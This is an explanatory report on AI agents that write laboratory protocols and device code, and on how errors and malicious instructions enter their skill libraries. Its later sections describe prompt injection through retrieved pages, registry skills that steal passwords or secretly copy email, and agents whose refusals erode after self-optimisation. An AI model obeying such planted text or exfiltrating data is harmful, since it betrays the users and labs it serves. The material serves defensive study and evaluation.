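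Qiu and colleagues compared this pipeline with FlashRAG, a general-purpose retrieval toolkit. Each system wrote protocols for 47 tasks with each of four models, for a total of 376. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | FlashRAG | BioMARS 2.0 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 86.7 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 78.4 | 94.7 | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0 | 93.9 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.5 | 90.1 | 17.8% |

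BioMARS 2.0 did better on 40 to 44 of the 47 tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four models, scored higher with the pipeline than the other three did with standard retrieval. The largest gains were in content accuracy (6.7 to 11.3 points out of 30) and procedural detail (2.9 to 4.2 points out of 10).

For example, the BioMARS 2.0 protocol for growing retinal tissue from mouse stem cells specified 5% oxygen for days 0 to 10 and 20% afterwards, with a complete change of medium on day 26 and half changes every two days from then on. The FlashRAG protocol specified none of this, and a trained biologist would notice that the oxygen level was missing but could not guess what it should be.

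These scores mainly measure how much of the source article's content the protocol keeps. The checklist for each task came from the user's request and the source article, software helped apply it, and domain experts confirmed the results. A protocol could score well and still fail in the laboratory if the article was wrong or incomplete. The experiment also compared two whole systems, so it does not separate the benefit of the plan from the benefit of choosing a good source.

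### From a sentence to laboratory functions

The next task is to connect the written protocol to what the laboratory's machines can do. BioMARS 2.0 uses two steps to turn the sentence "Medium is changed every other day" into the three calls shown earlier.

It first expands the sentence into operations, using the surrounding part of the protocol as context. The sentence doesn't name a medium, so "LIF + 2i" has to come from that context. The sentence also doesn't mention an incubator, but the dish needs to go in one because the cells would suffer on the workbench.

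The system then assigns each operation to one of the laboratory's functions and fills in the arguments. Fetching a container, removing liquid and adding liquid are separate functions, so one "change" needs at least two calls. The label R23 refers to the same dish throughout, so the dish that receives the fresh medium is the one that returns to the incubator. The three calls omit "every other day" because another part of the system handles scheduling.

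The system leaves the missing volume as "null" instead of inventing one, so whoever prepares the SOP can see the blank and fill it. But the removal function does not treat "null" as a value that still needs to be supplied, so a blank left unfilled is unsafe.

To measure how faithfully the calls matched the source, Qiu and colleagues scored 119 steps out of 100 points. Up to 30 points were for choosing the right operations:

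30 × 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of required operations that are present, FN the number missing and FP the number added without justification. If a medium change included the removal and the transfer but not the incubation, it would get 30 × 4/5 = 24 points. The other 70 points were for passing individual checks on the details. The table gives the average for each category, rescaled to 100.

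| Category (weight) | Qwen 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right operations (30) | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Values known from the source (25) | 83.3 | 71.6 |
| Objects and handling (25) | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| Required order (10) | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| Treatment of unknown values (10) | 97.9 | 95.7 |
| Overall | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Both models handled unknown values well, though a language model might be expected to make them up. They lost far more points on information that the source did contain. DeepSeek's version of the medium change, for example, used the wrong medium.

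The averages don't reflect how serious such a mistake is. If the medium were the only known value in that step and everything else were perfect, the step would still score 75, although the cells would spend days in the wrong liquid. An overall score of 84 therefore doesn't mean that a laboratory could run 84% of the steps. The 119 steps were also selected from 206, partly by whether the platform could perform them, so the scores are weak evidence about procedures that fit the equipment badly.

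### Building an SOP one module at a time

A protocol with its blanks marked is still not an SOP, and long SOPs are hard to write because their stages have to be consistent with each other. To build a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria can copy, a laboratory has to copy the insert, prepare the backbone, join the two, move the product into bacteria and test the colonies. A model that writes the whole SOP in one pass may make each stage plausible but call for more DNA in the joining step than the copying step yields.

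ProtoPilot, which Jiang and colleagues presented in June 2026, builds the SOP module by module to keep such dependencies in view. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, first drafts a plan of modules and a list of constraints that apply to the whole experiment. For each module it then gives a second agent, trained specifically to write protocols, the following information:

- the goal of the module
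- the parts of the SOP it has already accepted
- what later modules will need from this one
- the limits set by the user and the equipment

The second agent returns detailed steps with proposed quantities. The Orchestrator checks them against written criteria and either adds them to the SOP or sends that module back for revision. It can also stop and ask the user for information. For the plasmids, it asked about the DNA sequences, the backbone, the validation method, and the available reagents and equipment. Asking is probably the best way to get information that isn't in any article, such as what the laboratory has in its freezer.

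A coding agent uses a procedure library to turn the finished SOP into device code. The library's skills fall into three classes. Parameter-confirmation skills supply values a machine can use where descriptions are vague or missing. Layout skills assign plates, tubes and tips to positions on the robot's deck, and samples to wells. Operation and code skills convert each step into an instrument action and code it using the manufacturer's programming interface.

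The library grows as the system drafts, evaluates and revises skills in a cycle. The system bases each draft on experts' rules, the protocol at hand, the interface documentation and records of earlier tasks, and evaluates it using written criteria, code checks and feedback from execution. The experts' rules include practical knowledge that is often missing from both protocols and manuals, such as how to handle a material or avoid a common failure. Jiang and colleagues want the skills to capture such principles rather than the details of one protocol, so that the skills carry over to other instruments.

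Parameter-confirmation skills deserve the most suspicion. They fill the kind of gap that BioMARS 2.0 leaves as "null", because a robot eventually needs a number. If such a skill stored the rule that "change the medium" means "replace all of it", every later SOP without a stated amount would get a complete change. Someone reading the device code could not tell from the number that it came from a stored rule rather than from the article.

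Jiang and colleagues tested the written protocols on 294 tasks derived from 98 reference protocols in synthetic and molecular biology. ProtoPilot scored 94.7 out of 100 on their criteria. The next-best system, BioProAgent, scored 3.2 points lower, and every general-purpose model was more than six points behind ProtoPilot. ProtoPilot's score fell only slightly with difficulty, from 96.5 on basic tasks to 94.0 on complex ones with many stages.

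Three laboratory scientists also ranked the output of seven systems for 34 requests without knowing which system had written what. They put ProtoPilot first 70.6% of the time and among the top three 90.2% of the time. The size of its lead is uncertain because two of the scientists put it first for 82% and 91% of the requests, but the third did so for only 38%. Its first place is fairly secure, since none of them put any other system first for as many as 21% of the requests.

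These results support the way ProtoPilot writes protocols, but they provide little evidence about its skill library, which it uses only when turning the text into code. Jiang and colleagues tested the code separately, with software checks and real experiments. Those tests also compared whole systems, so they don't isolate what the growing library adds.

### Separating the experiment from the equipment

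If a robot adds the wrong volume, the cause may be a misread sentence, a faulty conversion or a badly configured instrument. When a model translates text directly into device code, anyone tracing the error has to infer from the commands how the model interpreted the sentence. LabCompiler, which Li and colleagues described in October 2026, records that interpretation in two graphs that contain no device commands.

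After the system has repaired defects in the protocol, it builds a *semantic experiment graph*. Each node is one operation, with the sentence it came from, its materials and containers, and its quantities and conditions. The links show which operations have to come first. Fixed rules then convert this into a *canonical action graph*, which uses only 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading. (It has this much in common with the typed protocol languages that some laboratories use.)

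The standard actions preserve differences that matter in the laboratory. Vortexing, shaking, stirring and inverting a tube are separate actions, although an author might call any of them "mixing". The rules also distinguish a centrifuge's rotational speed from its force, because the same speed produces a different force in a rotor of a different size. They do not fill in missing numbers, and they use a named placeholder for any value that becomes available only during the experiment.

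In simplified form, the two graphs represent the blue-dye instruction from earlier as follows:

```
Semantic graph
  op-add: add 100 uL blue dye to 17 occupied wells

Canonical graph
  norm-add-01: liquid_transfer(blue-dye -> target-01, 100 uL)  from op-add
  norm-add-02: liquid_transfer(blue-dye -> target-02, 100 uL)  from op-add
  ...
  norm-add-17: liquid_transfer(blue-dye -> target-17, 100 uL)  from op-add
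```

Each transfer keeps a reference to the operation it came from. The targets have no physical positions until a later step assigns them to wells on a particular plate and robot.

Suppose the robot adds 10 µl to every well instead of the 100 µl in the source sentence. If the semantic graph also has 10, the model misread the sentence. If the semantic graph is right and the canonical graph is wrong, the error is in the conversion rules. If both are right, the error is in the device code or the instrument. A misreading has to be corrected only in op-add, because running the rules again then corrects all 17 transfers. A laboratory that buys another robot can keep both graphs and replace only the device code.

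This argument rests on the design, since Li and colleagues did not measure how quickly people find errors with and without the graphs. They did test whether the semantic graph makes the result more accurate, by comparing the full system on 50 protocols with a version that wrote the canonical graph directly from the text. They measured fidelity, which is agreement with the source protocol, and stability, which is agreement between the graph of the original protocol and the graphs of ten reworded versions, with changes such as converted units or reordered content.

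| Measure | Without semantic graph | With semantic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: operations | 88.6 | 96.4 |
| Fidelity: details | 87.6 | 96.2 |
| Fidelity: relations between operations | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Stability: operations | 89.7 | 95.8 |
| Stability: details | 86.5 | 97.3 |
| Stability: relations between operations | 83.2 | 98.2 |

The semantic graph improved every measure, most of all the stability of the relations between operations. Two language models assigned the scores. Experts rescored 30% of the outputs, and their averages were within two points of the models'. A high stability score doesn't show that the system read a protocol correctly, because a system that misread every version in the same way would also appear perfectly stable.

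LabCompiler scored lower when it went on to assign work to machines and write their code. For this test, experts divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work, 376 for machines and 267 for people. LabCompiler assigned 74.7% of the units correctly. It produced code that passed the device's checks for 63.3% of the machine units, and the code scored 53.8 out of 100 for fidelity to the protocol. The best results from models working without LabCompiler were 63.2%, 50.4% and 46.4 on the same three measures.

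The fidelity score counts units without working code as zero, so the units with working code averaged roughly 85 (53.8 / 0.633). Most of the loss therefore seems to come from code that is missing or fails its checks, which a laboratory would discover before starting the experiment. A smaller share comes from code that passes its checks but departs from the protocol, and those errors reach the cells.

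## How mistakes get into the library

Mistakes enter a procedure library at six points, not counting instructions that someone plants on purpose. Where a mistake enters largely determines who can notice it.

| Where the mistake enters | How it shows later | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong, outdated, retracted or incomplete | Every procedure built on it has the same fault | A specialist, or someone who compares independent sources |
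| The source is sound but describes a different situation | The procedure works as published, but not on these cells, data or machines | Someone who knows both situations |
| Extraction loses or changes a value | The procedure disagrees with its own source | Anyone who compares the two |
| An invented value fills a gap | The value looks normal, and nothing in the source contradicts it | Someone who does this work regularly, or a reader who sees that the value has no source |
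| The applicability condition is too broad | Good results on some tasks, bad results on others | Someone who compares runs with and without the procedure |
| A faulty procedure gets in because one run happened to succeed | Occasional failures that look like bad luck | Someone who keeps count over many runs |

### Sources that are wrong or do not fit

Even a careful public reference can contain errors. Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, checked a public collection in which scientists had worked out by hand how more than 70 DNA-sequencing methods assemble their molecules. An AI agent compared each record with the original documents, and a human expert ruled on every substantive discrepancy. Of 69 confirmed problems, 54 were mistakes in the human-made records, which an agent retrieving those records would have copied.

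Outdated sources cause errors that are harder to see. If a new software release changes a default setting, a skill that relies on it keeps running but gives different results, whereas a removed function would make the skill crash and somebody would fix it. When a journal retracts an article, it marks the article, but a procedure that an agent extracted from it a year earlier carries no notice. The retraction is noticed only if someone recorded the procedure's source and checks it again.

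A source may also be sound but describe a different experiment from the one at hand. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols, 27 of them in cell culture and related tests. Each model got the published protocol, a question from the scientist's point of view and internet access. Another model graded the answers against the scientist's change, including its consequences for later steps. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse where the answer depended on unwritten knowledge of which approach an expert would consider best.

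These scores suggest that finding the right article still leaves much of the work to do. They don't mean that 40% of routine adaptations go wrong, because Sivakumar and colleagues selected hard tasks and didn't have people attempt them.

### Values that get lost, changed or made up

Extraction can damage a value before it reaches the model. Poon and colleagues converted five sequencing protocols from PDF with four programs. Three of them read the text stored in the file and preserved all 80 DNA sequences exactly. The fourth, which recognises characters from an image of the page, preserved 71 and had trouble with repeated letters such as GGGGGG. Such errors are easy to miss because a sequence with one G too few still looks like a sequence, just as 50 µl looks as reasonable as 500 µl.

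The models then introduced many more discrepancies. Ten agent systems, built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each reconstructed the same ten methods from the documents. Of the 100 results, 88 left out information that the documents contained and 77 added something the reference did not support. These figures count every result with at least one discrepancy, however small. The scoring could also penalise a chemically valid answer that represented the steps differently from the reference.

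Some of the additions probably come from the models' memory. Poon and colleagues tested three models by giving them only the name of each method. On average, the final DNA structures were closer to the correct ones than when the models had the documents, but fewer were exactly right. Memory seems to supply a typical version of each method without its distinguishing details.

Other additions are assumptions. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory automation agent whose errors came mainly from assuming things instead of asking the scientist. In one protocol, the agent assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. The protocol's structure was valid, so a format check alone would not have caught the omission.

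Suppose an agent has stored the rule that a medium change replaces all the medium. The source article gives no volume, so comparing the procedure with it won't expose the assumption. If the stem cells tolerate complete changes, the cultures do well and the invented value appears to be confirmed. The scientist who normally feeds the cells is most likely to object, but needs to see that the volume is missing before the agent supplies one.

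### Four kinds of protocol defect

A finished protocol shows the effects of these mistakes but not their origin. Li and colleagues, who built LabCompiler, sort the effects into four kinds, and the examples are theirs.

| Defect | Example | Why it looks plausible on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced parameter or reagent | "Incubate at 37°C" becomes "incubate at 4°C" | 4°C is a normal temperature for other incubations |
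| Deleted critical step | The quenching step, which stops a labelling reaction, disappears before the step that washes the cells | Every remaining step is correct |
| Inconsistency between distant steps | One step prepares N samples, and a later one uses reagents for M | Either number would be reasonable alone |
| Ambiguous operation or quantity | "Add 500 µl of PBS" (a salt solution) becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer" | Scientists often write like this for trained colleagues |

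Someone who checks a protocol one sentence at a time can therefore approve every sentence and still miss the defect. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a different classification that helps explain why. A step can have the wrong action, object or parameter, or it can depend on a state that the earlier steps have not produced. Washing labelled cells is a valid operation, but here the labelling reaction must have stopped first, and without the quenching step it has not. No sentence in the protocol contains this error, so to find it a reader has to check whether earlier steps provide what each step needs.

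Li and colleagues altered public protocols to make 2,000 defective ones, 500 for each of four kinds of defect. Each has a single defect, and the rules for introducing it kept the rest of the protocol intact. For example, a deleted step had to be one that a later step relied on. The models they tested had the most trouble recognising ambiguity, perhaps because vague wording is so common in sound protocols.

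They also collected 259 errors that people had made unprompted, in protocols by teams in the synthetic-biology competition iGEM. These errors fall into the same four kinds. But experts kept only protocols with one clear main defect and a defensible correction, so the collection leaves out protocols with several tangled faults and can't show how common each kind of error is.

The same kind of mistake can enter a protocol in several ways. A wrong temperature of 4°C may come from a misprint in the source article, a conversion error, a method for a different material, or the model's memory. Correcting the number fixes this protocol, but if the article is wrong, the next agent to read it will make the same mistake.

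### How often generated protocols contain errors

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *BioProBench*, measured omissions and additions on a large scale. They gathered 26,933 protocols written by people and derived about 556,000 exercises from them, with a test set of roughly 1,000 per task. In one task, a model gets key information from a protocol and has to write out the complete procedure. Software then compares the meaning of each generated step with the original steps, and counts two steps as a match if their similarity reaches 0.7, where 1 means identical. This gives two measures:

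- step recall = original steps with a match / all original steps
- step precision = generated steps with a match / all generated steps

All ten models had a recall below 43%, so by this measure each omitted more than half of the original steps. Precision was between 20% and 32%, so at least two-thirds of what the models wrote matched nothing in the original. Models also answered questions about operations better than questions about parameters. This is consistent with *PRISM*, which lists volumes, concentrations, incubation times and mixing cycles among the details that models often leave out.

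These numbers probably overstate the problem today. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the current version of *BioProBench*, which appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference, still reports on ten models. A model can also lose points for merging two steps or taking a legitimate alternative route, even though, as Shao and colleagues note, a protocol that differs from one reference protocol isn't necessarily wrong.

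When the system could search the collected protocols, step recall rose from 42.8% to 62.2%, though the system still left out more than a third of the steps. Some of the gain may depend on the test protocols coming from the same collection the system searched. In question answering, the same approach added 15 percentage points on Liu and colleagues' own test but only four on 108 questions from another benchmark.

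The sequencing study is a better guide to how rarely current models are completely accurate, although it tests reading more than writing. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each got the final DNA structure exactly right for only three to five of 20 methods. Even a small error can matter, because analysis software uses the structure to separate the letters that identify a cell from those that belong to its genes.

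### Conditions that are too broad, and lucky runs

Suppose the library holds a procedure for a complete medium change that is correct for stem-cell cultures, with the description "use when cells in culture need fresh medium". Another scientist is growing the retinal tissue from the previous section, which needs only half its medium replaced at each change after day 26. The agent chooses the procedure because the description fits, and the robot removes all the medium. The procedure continues to work for stem-cell cultures, so its record shows many successes and a few failures, and the scientist may reasonably blame the tissue.

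Software skills have the same problem. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 skills on software engineering tasks and found that four helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. It attributes the harm to skills that cover a whole technical field when the task needs only a small part of it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents chose skills much less accurately when the collection also contained similar-looking ones, although a related skill sometimes helped anyway.

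An agent can also create an overly broad rule by generalising from its own mistakes. Poon and colleagues had an agent study 58 sequencing methods in batches and write general rules after each batch. On five other methods, the agent scored lower on all four measures with the final rules and stored examples than it had at the start. Some of the rules were associated with missing intermediate molecules. This was a single learning run, so it doesn't show how often such a decline happens.

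Averages tend to hide this kind of harm. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) paired models that wrote skills with agents that used them, and found that the skills improved performance in 75% of pairings and lowered it in 25%. The skills lowered performance in 13% of pairings for spreadsheet work and software repair, but in 47% for ALFWorld, a simulated household. Attributing a failure to a skill requires running the same task with and without it, as *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) does, but an ordinary user sees only one of the two runs.

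Many systems nevertheless store a procedure after a single success. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts are faulty, a faulty draft still succeeds in half its runs, and a sound one always succeeds. After one run, the library admits 80 sound drafts and 10 faulty ones, so 11% of new entries are faulty. Requiring three independent successes would reduce that to 3% (2.5 of 82.5). But repeating the same task may not give independent runs. A script that removes duplicate customers by name will work every time on a file in which no two customers share a name, and only a different file will expose the fault.

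### Whether learned skills survive a change of context

Lei, Wan and colleagues tested this in *SkillEvolBench* (May 2026). They wrote 180 tasks in 30 families, covering work such as debugging, data processing and scheduling. The six tasks in each family share an underlying procedure. An agent first attempts three learning tasks. A separate model call uses a summary of the run and the test feedback to write a skill or revise an existing one. The researchers then freeze the library and give the agent three new tasks. One includes the need for the procedure in a broader request, one offers a misleading shortcut that would pass a superficial check, and one requires several skills together. The agent also repeats the learning tasks with the finished library.

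The table gives average success rates over ten model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The skills in the middle column come from the agents' own runs, with revisions after later failures. In the last column, agents got summaries of the earlier runs instead of skills.

| Tasks | No skills | Skills from experience | Summaries of earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks, repeated with the stored material | 40% (first attempt) | 44% | 48% |
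| Changed context | 38% | 37% | 42% |
| Misleading shortcut | 44% | 38% | 45% |
| Several skills together | 22% | 21% | 26% |

The skills helped on the tasks they came from but not on new ones, and they made agents more likely to fail when a shortcut was available. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the learning tasks but fell from 46.7% to 36.7% on the shortcut tasks. A company that tested its library only on past work would have seen a clear improvement. Results for a single model are noisy because one task changes the score by 3.3 points in each of the new categories, but eight of the ten configurations did worse on the new tasks overall and only one did better.

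Bad writing is probably only part of the explanation. Lei and colleagues also supplied skills that people had refined but that were deliberately left incomplete. Without revision, these skills lowered the average on new tasks by 2.4 points. Agents may therefore be poor at recognising where a skill stops being useful, whoever wrote it. The better results with summaries suggest that turning a run into a skill also discards details that matter later.

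That last finding doesn't hold everywhere. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on live economic data. A matching skill raised their success rate from 41.0% to 49.3%, while one raw record of an earlier run lowered it to 7.0%. The format may explain the difference, because Lei and colleagues condensed their records first. Agents with the raw record may also have stopped too early, since they took eight steps on average, against 20 without it. Matching skills turned 46 of 300 outcomes from failure into success, but they also turned 21 from success into failure.

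## How unsafe instructions get into the library

A wrong volume or an outdated setting gets into a library by accident, so the harm it does is arbitrary. An attacker chooses the harm and tries to hide it. The attacker can plant text in a document that the agent will retrieve, or publish a harmful skill for people and agents to install. A procedure can also be dangerous because the agent that wrote it overlooked a hazard.

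### Text planted in a document

A prompt injection is text in a document or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can work because the model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where a page begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. Suppose an agent is collecting methods for changing cell-culture medium, and one web page contains a sound method plus a request that AI agents send the laboratory's files to an outside address. The agent may carry out this request, which a scientist would ignore or never see.

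If the agent is writing a procedure, it may include the transfer as a step. The library then stores that step in the agent's own words, without the label that marked the text as coming from outside, so a later agent will read it as part of a trusted procedure. A safeguard that inspects incoming web pages won't help if the later agent doesn't open any. The later agent may also have more access than the first, for instance to a robot or to patient records.

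Storage makes a rare success more valuable to an attacker. If agents obeyed a planted instruction 1% of the time, an attacker who got them to read it 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). One success may be enough in a shared library, because later tasks reuse the stored procedure.

Attackers can plant code in the same way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) made 371 samples by inserting harmful code into eight popular GitHub projects. They gave each sample to an agent as retrieved text and asked it to package the project as a reusable tool. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 27 samples (7.3%), while GPT-4o refused one.

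When the researchers told the agents to assess each project's safety first, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently recognise much of the harmful code but did not check for it without being told to. Even with the instruction, about three in ten harmful projects became tools. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The refusal rates also don't measure how many harmless projects an agent would reject if given the same instruction.

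### Harmful skills in public registries

A registry is a public site that lists skills for others to install. An attacker who publishes there doesn't have to trick an agent into writing anything, because the user installs the whole procedure and usually gives it permission to do whatever the user can do on that computer.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common harmful skills were. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Pattern-matching software, with GPT-5.2 reading the written instructions, flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its commands, file access and network traffic. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then independently compared each skill's behaviour with its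 description, and confirmed 157 as malicious. Running the skills matters because many legitimate programs also read passwords, and only running a program shows where it sends them.

The 157 skills make up 0.16% of the sample. A single actor published 85 of them (54.1%), using one template to imitate 85 different brands. Without that actor, the rate would be about 0.07%, so the overall figure depends heavily on a few publishers.

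The count is also a minimum, since each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues checked by hand 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks, which would mean about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the hand-checked skills contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and some of those may also be harmful.

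Unlike ordinary malware, the confirmed skills had most of their harmful content in SKILL.md, which contained 84.2% of the 632 harmful elements, while program files contained only 8.5%. Most of the skills (118) had the agent download and run outside code, typically to steal passwords. Twenty-four, including eight of those 118, tried to override the agent's other instructions. One email skill, for example, directed agents to copy every message to an outsider without telling the user. The registries have since removed all 157 skills.

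Harmful skills were much more common on ClawHub, the registry of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, in early 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills there and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, the company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious, about 75 times the rate in the larger study. All but six of the 341 came from one campaign, ClawHavoc. Jiang and colleagues put the campaign's total at nearly 1,200 skills. The two rates come from different registries and were measured differently, but both suggest that the danger on a registry at a given time depends mostly on whether a large campaign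 is running there.

ClawHub responded in February by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that the registry approves skills the scan finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw warned that plain-language instructions telling an agent to do harm will not match a virus signature.

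Harmful skills continued to get through. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Three delivered password-stealing software. The other two made money for their publishers through the agents' normal work. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

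A later campaign spread through imitations of popular coding skills. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, reports that it has run since July 2026 and that one copy was still on the registry skills.sh after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories with the harmful files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were copies of other repositories, and 20 belonged to genuine developers whose projects the attacker had altered using a stolen access key.

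A scan also cannot detect changes made after it. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which a security firm placed a harmless-looking skill in popular marketplaces. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the content of a web page that the skill told agents to consult. Real attackers change skills after publication too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords, and that one family of such skills reached 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since one user can download a skill many times and early downloads may have been clean.

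### Harm that nobody intended

An agent can also write a dangerous procedure while trying to do its job well. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a file archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to create and store a tool. The second could involve a hazard, such as an archive from a stranger that might overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

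Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. These figures don't show how much of the danger came from storing the tool, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake.

In 34.5% of the tests, the stored tool itself was vulnerable, and a good admission check could have rejected it. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check between two steps. Inspecting the tool before storing it would not have prevented these failures.

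A tool that is safe for one task can also be unsafe for another. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent wrote a tool that removes personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the same tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The tool worked as designed, but its applicability condition was too broad. In most procedures that would be an ordinary error, but here it exposed private data.

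Optimising a procedure for performance can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues let a system improve its own workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds. The resulting workflow wrote three solutions independently, then combined them into the best answer. This looked harmless, but the share of harmful programming requests that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request tended to be the most harmful. Harmful guidance can also form through an agent's recorded experience. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it stored strategies from its own past work, and 54.4% afterwards.

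Two stored laboratory procedures can each be correct but create a hazard when combined. For example, disinfecting used medium with bleach and collecting acidic waste in a bottle are both routine, but if the procedures send the bleach and the acid to the same container, they produce chlorine gas. A model therefore has to know which hazards to look for before it can write a safe protocol or recognise an unsafe combination. *LabSafety Bench* (2026) tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. None of the models tested on identifying hazards scored above 70%. This is evidence that a model can write fluent protocols and still recognise hazards poorly, but it is weaker evidence of how often current models miss hazards, because the models tested are older than those now in use.

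### Defences at the point of entry

The most direct defence against planted text is to mark everything the agent retrieves as untrusted and tell the model to use it for facts but not follow any instructions in it. This is easy to do and helps, as the jump in refusals after a simple warning shows, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Shao and colleagues found a similar limit with stored text. Telling the coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

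A stronger version separates the agent that reads web pages from the agent that writes to the library. The reader cannot change the library. It fills in a fixed form, for example with the medium, the volume, the temperature and the sentence that supports each value. The writer cannot browse and works only from the form. Ordinary software can reject a form in which the volume is not a number, which leaves little room for a request to send files somewhere. The quoted sentences could still contain such a request, so the writer should not see them. A false volume still passes because it looks just like a true one, so the separation protects the agent's behaviour better than the content of the procedure.

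Operators can also limit the sources. A laboratory might allow only journals, manufacturers' pages and a few protocol collections, though it would then miss useful methods elsewhere. Even a trusted source can change hands, as happened with the 20 developers whose repositories were altered. It is safer to keep a copy of the exact version someone reviewed, and to prohibit skills that fetch further instructions from the web when they run.

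Scanning is the best-measured defence. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources and 27 from the scanners' own test sets. A language model generated the other 3,214 from known attack patterns. Each generated skill was included only if its harmful behaviour appeared when an agent ran it in isolation or, for attacks through instructions alone, if the agent recognised and refused it. Including the refused skills may make that group somewhat easier to detect. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The table gives results for six of the twelve scanner configurations.

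| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many scanning engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

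The scanners that use a language model find most malicious skills but raise many false alarms, while the others raise few false alarms but miss most malicious skills. Both kinds make errors because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on the task. Many good skills install a helper program or ask for a password, so a scanner has to determine whether the skill's advertised purpose justifies the action.

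Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare malicious skills are. If 0.16% of 100,000 skills were malicious, as in the registry study, the Sentry scanner would catch about 157 of the 160 malicious ones but also flag about 23,400 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. VirusTotal would catch only about 35 and raise about 100 false alarms. If 12% of the skills were malicious, as on ClawHub in February, more than a third of Sentry's alarms would be real. A company that installs ten skills a year can investigate every alarm, but a registry with a million skills can't. These calculations assume that ordinary skills trigger false alarms as often as the popular ones in the test.

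Detection also depends on the kind of attack. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with harmful code but 74.8% of those that worked through instructions alone. Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. In the paper's results, Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of the instruction-only skills, although the abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on such attacks.

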